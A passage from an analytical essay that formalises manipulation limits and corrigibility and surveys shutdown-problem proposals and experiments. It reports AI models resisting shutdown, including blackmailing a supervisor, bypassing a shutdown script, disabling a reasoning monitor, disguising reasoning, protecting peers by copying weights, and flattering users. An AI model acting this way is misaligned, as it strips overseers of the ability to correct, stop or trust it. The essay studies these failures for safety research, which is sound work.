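By varying the hidden interest, an auditor can avoid judging whether the assistant was honest. If the recommendation shifts towards Acme when Acme pays, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the assistant lied, flattered or picked true facts selectively, because the sponsor shouldn't have mattered. This makes the hidden-interest limit the most usable of the three, although it covers only interests that somebody has thought to vary.

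The definition therefore misses manipulation that serves no such interest. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that learns to draw people into long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent. It does this to every user, and changing the sponsor does not change its behavior. The same is true of an assistant that has learned in training to flatter all its users. To apply the definition to these systems, a tester would have to vary the training objective. That means training a second model without that objective and arguing that the two models do not differ in any other way that matters.

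## Shutdown-respecting behaviour as a comparison of executions

Developers who find that an assistant flatters all its users will want to retrain it or switch it off, and a corrigible assistant lets them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) introduced the term in a discussion of agents that maximize a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. With almost any such function, the agent can score higher by continuing to run, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

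On their definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they add that it should not cause the press itself and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. These requirements need different kinds of evidence:

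| Requirement | What one has to look at |
| --- | --- |
| Stops when someone presses the button | One execution |
| Repairs or reports a broken button | One execution |
| Does not try to prevent or cause the press | Two executions that differ in a chosen respect |
| Does not manipulate its programmers | Two executions, as with other manipulation |
| People can still correct it and any agents it builds | Another possible execution, in which they do |
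| Otherwise pursues its goal well | The average over all executions |

Some attempts to prevent a shutdown are visible in a single execution. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. "Never threaten anyone" is a trace property, and this trace violates it. But an agent that tries to prevent a shutdown only by sounding reassuring in its daily report may leave a trace that an innocent agent could also have produced.

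The word "try" causes another difficulty. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that corrigibility is partly about an agent's intentions, which a definition based on executions can't capture.

"People can still correct it" requires influence instead of forbidding it. One way to write this, not taken from the literature, is

for every execution r and every time m before shutdown, some execution r′ is the same as r up to m, and in r′ someone later presses the button and the system stops.

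This is a hyperliveness property, so no finite set of observations can refute it, and refinement can break it. For example, a specification might leave open whether the agent locks the server room. If the implementation always locks it, no execution remains in which someone reaches the shutdown button.

### What should differ between the two executions

An obvious way to formalize "does not try to prevent the press" fails to rule out agents that disable the button. It compares an execution in which someone presses the button at noon with one in which nobody does, and requires the same actions before noon. Every deterministic agent that can't foresee the press passes this test, including one that cuts the button's wire at nine in the morning, because it cuts the wire in both executions.

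The difference therefore has to be something the agent can observe, such as whether the button works. A candidate formula, again not from the literature, is

Pr(actions before any press | the button works) = Pr(actions before any press | the button is disconnected).

A small grid world from *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) illustrates what the comparison detects. An agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown signal, and a switch elsewhere disables the signal. The agent's best route includes a detour to the switch if it has to obey signals, but goes straight to the target if signals have no effect. The agent fails the comparison because these routes differ.

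Hudson's own definition of corrigibility is also a comparison of this kind. A goal is corrigible if the best actions are the same whether updates sent through a designated channel take effect or the goal persists through them. Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's goal, because it concerns optimal actions. In contrast, a tester can estimate the two probabilities in the candidate formula from behaviour alone.

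The candidate formula accepts an agent that cuts every wire it finds, live or dead, so the formula needs a separate rule against cutting wires. It also conflicts with the repair requirement, because an agent that discovers a disconnected button should report it, and the report is a difference in behaviour. The report would need an exemption, like the one for an assistant that discloses its sponsor.

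One could instead require that the agent leave the probability of a press unchanged:

Pr(press, with this agent) = Pr(press, with a reference agent).

This condition compares two systems, so somebody has to choose the reference system. It also forbids honest warnings. Suppose an agent finds a dangerous fault in itself and tells its operators, which raises the probability that they press the shutdown button from 0.05 to 0.9. The agent violates the condition, while one that keeps quiet may satisfy it. For a similar reason, Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage such requests.

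Forbidding only reductions in the chance of a shutdown-button press doesn't work either. Soares and colleagues note that an agent might take extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which could reassure the programmers and make a press less likely.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), independence is a property of the agent's preferences. Preferences among tasks should not depend on preferences about shutdown, or vice versa. This removes the need to choose a reference agent, but an outsider can't directly observe whether the independence holds.

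### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its task and 4 from shutting down when asked, and people will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 4 = 7 points. If the agent loses 1 point by blocking the button, blocking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent blocks it. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 gives the agent a reason to cause a press instead, because leaving the button alone is then worth 15 and causing a press is worth 20. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do deliberate harm to make people press. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work, an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state. It shuts down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

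Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed, sets the reward for shutdown so that the agent expects the same either way. Let a be the agent's first action, U_N its normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6 if the agent leaves the button alone, so leaving it alone is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 9. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after a press and never gives up normal utility just to change the probability of a press.

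The same compensation removes any reason to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose the agent writes software for construction machines, and making them stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work. The agent will skip this work, even though it is small and however dangerous the machines are, because f compensates the agent for whatever they do after a press. Utility indifference therefore fails the requirement that new agents obey shutdown commands.

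It can also lead an agent to cause its own shutdown. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and f makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. A comparison with a disconnected button would reveal this incentive, since the agent gains nothing from the arm there.

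Causal indifference, a later version by Jessica Taylor, sets the instruction by intervention instead of conditioning on it. The agent maximizes

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

Forcing the button to stay unpressed doesn't change the coin, so the arm is no longer worth building. The second term also gives the agent a reason to make the machines stop.

Neither version of the objective gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an agent with either objective obeys every instruction but first manipulates the person, who may then fail to request a shutdown they want. The person's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

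Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility (2016) specifies a policy instead of a utility function. As Hudson describes it, the agent follows the best policy for its original goal until a shutdown signal arrives, then shuts down. This requires a world model that contains neither the agent nor the signals. Such a model prevents the agent from planning to circumvent the shutdown button, but also from repairing it. Nayebi (2025) adds in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that the method doesn't ensure honesty or corrigible successors.

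### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a behavioural version of corrigibility, shutdown instructability, for an agent and a person together. H is the person's instruction, S is the state of the system and any subagents, and 0 means shutdown in both cases. U is the person's utility. The definition has three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, E[U] < E[U if the system shuts down].
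- Caution: E[U if the system shuts down] ≥ 0.

The intervention in the first condition matters because an agent that prevents anyone from requesting a shutdown never disobeys a request, so none of its traces show disobedience. By setting H to 0, a tester can find out what the agent would do if asked to shut down.

An agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, and caution rules this out. Without caution, an agent could take over a hospital's drug supply so completely that switching it off would kill patients, so vigilant staff would leave it running.

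Carey and Everitt prove that the person's expected utility is never negative if all three conditions hold. The conditions still permit manipulation about other matters. For example, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant person would not switch it off. Designers can't check vigilance and caution directly without knowing the person's utility function U, and if they knew U, they could build an agent that maximizes it instead.

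A related test is what would happen if people changed their minds. One agent in Carey and Everitt's paper manipulates the person into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It shuts down exactly when the person would benefit, so its results look good. But if the person came to care only about being obeyed, the agent would still invert every instruction, and the person's expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 after a shutdown. This agent lacks a property that Alexander Turner called non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive under all changes of mind that preserve vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

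### Indifference to the length of a run

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem generalises the problem that utility indifference addresses. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

Thorstad argues that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's preferences may then prefer to stop. In the terms used here, the request is an input that must affect what the agent does. The argument assumes that the agent cares about those preferences and isn't badly mistaken about them. Carey and Everitt give an example of such a mistake, in which a person wants one of three options. An agent that tries to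 maximize the person's utility, but misjudges how manipulation distorts their answers, achieves an average utility of −2/3, while an agent that doesn't manipulate and follows instructions achieves 2/3.

Thornley's solution is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST):

the agent prefers one history h to another history h′ only if h and h′ have the same length.

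Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in grid worlds to approximate this. As Thorstad reports, they scored each agent on two measures. With L for the length of a run,

Neutrality = −Σ_l Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l);

Usefulness = Σ_l Pr(L = l) · (average coins collected in runs of length l) / (highest achievable average in runs of length l).

Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the length, so it is highest when all available lengths are equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

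Suppose an agent can collect one coin before a shutdown at step 2, or delay the shutdown until step 5 and collect ten:

| | Always delays | Delays half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Usefulness | 1 | 1 |
| Average coins | 10 | 5.5 |

Both agents have a Usefulness of 1 because they collect everything they can in the time they have. If the later coins increase to 1,000, the neutral agent still delays only half the time. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax and doubts that it is justified without better evidence that agents will resist shutdown.

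We can also write neutrality as noninterference, with the coins available later as the high input and the length of the run as the low output:

Pr(L = l | later coins = c) = Pr(L = l | later coins = c′).

The definition therefore requires this loss, and better training can't remove it. Neutrality also allows an agent to influence the shutdown time, since the neutral agent delays shutdown in half its runs. Hudson separately objects that POST agents treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. POST alone doesn't make an agent repair its shutdown button or keep people informed.

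### Ranked objectives

Nayebi replaces the single utility with a weighted sum of five:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

The five objectives, from highest weight to lowest, reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, making only true statements, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on lower objectives can outweigh a violation of a higher one. For waiting, this requires α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, where B is the largest possible task reward. With weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and B = 1, failing to wait loses 20 points and can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19.

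The second objective compares an action with doing nothing:

U₂ = −|Pr(switch works after doing nothing) − Pr(switch works after the action)|.

It concerns whether the switch works, not whether people press it, so it permits honest warnings. But because of the absolute value, repairing a broken switch counts as much against the agent as breaking a working one. An agent that stays silent about a fault also satisfies the truthfulness objective, because it has said nothing false.

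Nayebi proves that a single-round agent with exact objectives always waits for approval. If learning and planning introduce a total error of ε, the probability of a violation is at most Cε, where C depends on the weights. For T rounds with discount factor γ, which sets how much the next round's rewards count now, the bound contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

The multi-round theorem also requires certain safety margins to exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ). One of these margins is smaller than α₄, while the required gaps make the sum in brackets more than 4.5α₄, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/9 and γ below 0.1. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that value a reward in the next round less than a tenth as much as one now. With γ this small, the factor exceeds 111 for three rounds and a billion for ten, so the bound is informative only for tiny errors or very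 short tasks.

Nayebi proves that no algorithm can always decide whether an agent that an attacker may have altered will ever violate the requirements. Checking a limited number of the agent's steps is feasible.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, including shutdown, and then removes the reason to use it. Each action has a part i, which is 0 for refusing and 1 for accepting. Let Q(s, a₀) be the total reward that the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a in state s and refused. The new reward for the action is

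R(s, a_i) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0,

where δ is a small bonus. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward. In the grid world with the shutdown signal, the values might be as follows, with δ = 0.1:

| Plan | Value under original goal | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
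| Disable the signal first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The best plan is now to go straight and accept a shutdown. The detour no longer helps, because refusing would have carried no penalty. The arm in the coin example gains nothing either, since Q is the value when the agent refuses the press.

Hudson proves that the method makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance before an update request. The basic version doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, or from building agents that refuse them. An extension penalises building such agents but assumes that the designer already has a list of the actions that build them. Hudson also warns that a corrigible agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

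### Counting the ways to correct a system

The proposals so far mostly limit unwanted influence on the button. Turner's policy-modification corrigibility, from *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), measures the influence that people should have. It is

max over p of I(human policy now; AI policy at time n),

where p is a probability distribution over the policies that the human could follow. The mutual information I is the same quantity as Shannon leakage, so the measure is the Shannon capacity of a channel from the person's policy to the AI's later policy.

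Suppose people can install any of eight policies by typing one of eight codes. The installed policy reveals which code they typed, so if all codes are equally likely, the measure is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It is still 3 bits if all eight policies are harmful, or if the system inverts every request, installing policy 8 for code 1, policy 7 for code 2 and so on, because each code still leads to a different policy.

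The post acknowledges the inverted case and another in which the AI kills the person just before making the change they asked for. A commenter adds that choosing freely among 10⁵⁰ bad policies would score higher (about 166 bits) than choosing among 10³⁰ good ones (about 100 bits). The commenter suggests giving more weight to changes people might want, but this again requires knowing what they value.

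The measure also misses simple obedience. An agent with the fixed policy "work until someone presses the button, then stop" scores zero if nobody can change that policy, even though it stops every time. A low score means that people can't reprogram the agent, but they may not be able to get the behaviour they want even when the score is high. Obedience under intervention is more specific because it requires that commanding the agent to stop makes it stop.

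### Experiments on shutdown resistance

According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems, which the models called up one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to deactivate it. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

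Schlatter and colleagues then changed the instructions. Telling models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and to 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 needed stronger wording:

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Resisted shutdown |
| --- | --- |
| Comply with shutdown requests | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |

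Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be hard to eliminate. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) found that clearer instructions eliminated it in three leading models. The resistance stopped when the models were told either that complying meant continuing to use the command or that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

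This last result counts against self-preservation as the explanation, because a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when told it would be replaced. The conflict between the instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown explains the behaviour of o3 and GPT-5 fairly well. It explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, because Grok 4 usually resisted even after an instruction that resolved the conflict. Thorstad adds that this is one task without serious consequences and that most of the difficulty came from one model. Newer models have replaced all three.

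These experiments vary the instructions but not whether the model faces a shutdown. A more direct test would give models the same task with a script that ends the task early without shutting them down. If models bypassed both scripts equally often, they would probably be trying to finish the task rather than avoid shutdown. But a model that bypasses the shutdown script after being told to comply is disobedient whatever its motive.

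Hudson tested three other models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. The percentages are averages over the three models:

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told how to disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
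| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated about as often with the transformed goal but almost stopped interfering with the monitor. This fits the transformation's purpose of allowing correction without improving the goal itself. But Hudson changed only the prompt, so the result shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal. Training a model to have such a goal might work better or worse, and Hudson leaves that test to future experiments.

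## What composition failures predict for AI systems

Most of the shutdown experiments described so far tested one model on its own. In use, a model may talk to one person for hours, work with other models, or run inside a program that restarts it. The composition theorems show that a property of the parts can fail in the whole, but not that it will, so finding one group of models that keeps the property wouldn't refute them. To make testable predictions, we have to claim that such failures happen regularly under stated conditions.

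### A truthful assistant and a rational user

The feedback results suggest that when two parties react to each other, testing each one only with inputs prepared in advance will often miss failures that arise from their interaction.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a loop of this kind. A user is unsure which of two views is true. In each round, the user states one of the views, choosing each with probability equal to their current belief in it. The assistant looks at two facts, each of which supports the true view with probability 0.6, and reports one. The user then updates by Bayes' rule, assuming the assistant picked the fact at random. A sycophantic assistant instead picks a fact that supports the stated view, if there is one. In the version considered here, the assistant never says anything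 false.

From these numbers we can work out how often the assistant reports a fact that supports the false view:

| Opinions the user states | Assistant picks at random | Assistant picks to please |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the true view | 40% | 16% |
| Always the false view | 40% | 64% |
| Half of each, from a script | 40% | 40% |

A tester who uses the script and counts misleading facts would find no difference between the two assistants. But a real user's opinions follow their beliefs, so a user who starts to favour the false view states it more often, hears more facts that support it and becomes more certain. Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user who starts at even odds and hears 12 more facts for the false view than for the true one becomes over 99% certain of the false view.

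Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With the truthful assistant, users became 99% certain of the false view significantly more often than with an impartial one, even when the assistant tried to please them in only 10% of its replies. Warning users about sycophancy reduced the problem but didn't remove it. To isolate the effect of the loop, they also simulated an assistant that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled unsuspecting users less often than one that invented evidence to please them.

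This is only a simulation, and it doesn't match McCullough's counters exactly. Each counter passed its own test, but the sycophantic assistant fails a relational test on its own, because its choice of facts depends on the user's opinion (16% against 64%). Comparing pairs of executions would reveal this dependence, which checking the truth of each statement would miss.

An experiment with people could refute the feedback explanation. One group would talk to the assistant normally, and each person in a second group would receive the replies the assistant wrote to someone in the first. If both groups became certain of false views equally often, the feedback loop would not be the cause.

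### Teams of models

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single models with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. In the consulting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale than a team did. Single models refused more often, but the difference was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. If one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", though they don't claim that every model shows the gap.

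Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, which is impossible with the data they used. A team consisted of a manager and eight programmers. The table shows how the share of cases caught changed when a team replaced a single agent:

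| Model | Change in percentage points (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a small gap on one task doesn't show that a model's teams will behave well on a different one.

These results support the conclusion that a team needs its own tests, but they don't support feedback as the explanation. The programmers in the basic team couldn't message each other, and the manager coordinated them only by handing out tasks. Adding a group chat, which introduces feedback, narrowed the gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program for harm, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their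 own subtask.

Teams of agents can also fail in a simpler way, without feedback. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this and acknowledges that security researchers have studied it for decades. In 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one capability at once. This shows that agents often combine capabilities, but it doesn't show that dangerous combinations are common.

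*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the strength and form of a group's biases change with the number of agents, in ways that comparing one agent with one group can't explain. Testers should therefore use the same number of agents as the planned deployment.

### Shutdown when another agent is involved

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. Some disabled shutdown processes or deliberately introduced errors into their answers, and some tried to copy model weights to other servers. The models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present. The experimenters only told the models about past interactions with the peer, so the results can be explained without a loop between two running agents.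 The results show that shutdown behaviour depends on an input that the usual tests leave out, namely information about another model.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, analyse a loop between agents mathematically. They start from the off-switch game, in which an agent that is unsure what a person wants can do better by letting the person decide. In their version, each of two agents can act on its own or ask the person. The game counts as corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both to ask. In an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

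Such an equilibrium exists only for some of the beliefs the agents may hold about the game and the person. If one agent's best choice depends on what the other does, the agents may even become less willing to ask as the person becomes more rational. The games are very small, with two or three actions per agent, but they show that a solution to the shutdown problem for one agent may not work for two.

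Across all these settings, the prediction would be wrong if single-agent tests forecast a team's behaviour about as accurately as repeated tests of that team do. They did for Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis task. Many more such results across models and tasks would suggest that testing agents separately is enough.

### A hundred small influences

Suppose each message from an assistant satisfies the hidden-interest limit with ε = 0.1, a factor of at most about 1.105 per message. For a conversation of 100 messages, basic composition gives

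e^(100 × 0.1) = e^10 ≈ 22,000.

The advanced theorem, with δ = 10⁻⁵, gives a total ε of

0.1 · √(200 · ln 10⁵) + 10 · (e^0.1 − 1) ≈ 4.8 + 1.05 ≈ 5.9,

which is a factor of roughly 350. Apart from the small δ, the limit on each message would therefore still allow the sponsor to raise the probability of a decision from 0.2% to 70%.

These are upper limits, not estimates of what will happen. Suppose, more typically, that each message independently favours Bolt with probability 0.525 if Bolt pays and 0.475 if Acme pays. A customer who follows a single message is 1.105 times as likely to choose Bolt when Bolt pays as when Acme pays. A customer who reads 100 messages and chooses Bolt only if more than half favour it will choose Bolt about 66% of the time when Bolt pays and 27% when Acme pays. That ratio of 2.4 is far below 350 but enough to change many decisions.

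The calculation carries over only if each message stays within its limit regardless of what the user and assistant have said before, and if the sponsor has no other way to reach the customer. Persuasion also fades with time, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, so messages spread over a year may have less total influence than the same number sent in one afternoon. A trial could test whether influence accumulates by varying the length of the conversation. The prediction would be wrong if a sponsor had no more effect on decisions after 100 messages than after one.

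### Fixed choices and further training

An assistant that recommends Bolt 52% of the time when Bolt pays and 48% when Acme pays satisfies the limit with ε = 0.08, as well as the weaker definitions that only require both answers to remain possible. If the developer then makes it always give its most probable answer, it will recommend Bolt every time Bolt pays and never when Acme pays, which violates the limit for every ε. The developer has only removed randomness, as a programmer does when refining a specification. If the probability of recommending Bolt had been the same under both sponsors, the most probable answer would have been the same too, provided that the sponsor doesn't affect how the assistant breaks ties.

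The refinement results predict that a property shown to hold for a range of behaviours can fail once someone chooses which of them the system will use. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, can add behaviours as well as remove them, so even properties that refinement preserves may not hold afterwards.

The evidence on fine-tuning mostly concerns whether models refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that ordinary training data could weaken refusals even when the people doing the training meant no harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several later studies with similar results. But *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmless examples it studied weakened safety only when they conflicted strongly enough with the model's tendency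 to refuse and the model couldn't resolve the conflict through some superficial feature of the text.

Refusing a harmful request is a property of one execution, so these studies are only indirect evidence about relational properties. Retraining can also improve a relational property, as it did when Irpan and colleagues trained models to ignore their users' opinions. A direct test would measure the sponsor's effect on an assistant before and after routine fine-tuning. If the effect stayed the same across many models and datasets, the prediction would be wrong for fine-tuning.

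### Restarts and missing channels

Many guarantees ignore whether a run finishes, although this can reveal about one bit. If an outer program restarts the system and each run reveals a different bit, the bits add up. Fourteen runs would be enough to identify a four-digit PIN, since 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. Garby and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in an existing agent defence, where a retry loop outside the information-tracking part lets an attacker collect such bits. The prediction fails if every run reveals the same bit, because the total then stays at one. A designer can also limit the leak by limiting the number of restarts.

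Any proof of isolation also depends on a complete list of the ways components can communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The failure was in the model's boundary, not in composition, because the agents were never the separate components that the design assumed. We can predict that agents sharing infrastructure will find channels that their designers left off the list. If agents in a given system have a strong reason to communicate and keep trying but fail, that would be evidence against the prediction for that system.

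### What composable guarantees would cost

Engineers could instead require properties that do compose, such as restrictiveness. In the simulated conversations, the loop would break if the assistant alone had to choose its facts without regard to the user's opinion, but the assistant then couldn't respond to a misunderstanding. If a user wrongly says that a vaccine contains live virus, a helpful answer addresses that belief, but strict independence requires the same answer the assistant would give someone who had never mentioned it.

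A smaller per-message influence budget can keep the total ε for 100 messages at 1. Each message may then have an ε of 0.01 under basic composition, or about 0.02 under the advanced composition theorem with δ = 10⁻⁵. The number of test runs needed grows with 1/ε², so checking these limits would take about 100 and 25 times as many runs, respectively, as checking ε = 0.1.

For actions, designers can put the guarantee in the programming language. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), agents write their actions as code in Scala 3, and the compiler rejects any code that would exceed its access rights, whichever model wrote it. The paper reports no significant loss of performance on two benchmarks, whereas Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the share of tasks it completed. The benchmarks and policies differ, so this doesn't show that strict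 policies now cause little loss of performance. Access rights also don't govern the quality of permitted actions, so a sepsis program that misses most patients with sepsis may not violate any of them.

Srinivasan and colleagues found a remedy for the sepsis teams. The manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer got the authority to change anything that violated them. Together, these measures reliably brought the teams back to the single-agent range. They don't provide a composable guarantee, so a new team would still need its own test.

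Checking the whole system exactly is harder. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will run a dangerous program. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Designers can avoid the worst case by building systems that are easy to check. For example, in Spera's model a fast algorithm finds everything a group of agents can do together, but only if someone has listed all their capabilities and how these combine.

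None of these methods applies to a person who is part of the system. Restrictiveness protects a composed system only if every component is restrictive, and a developer can't require that of users.
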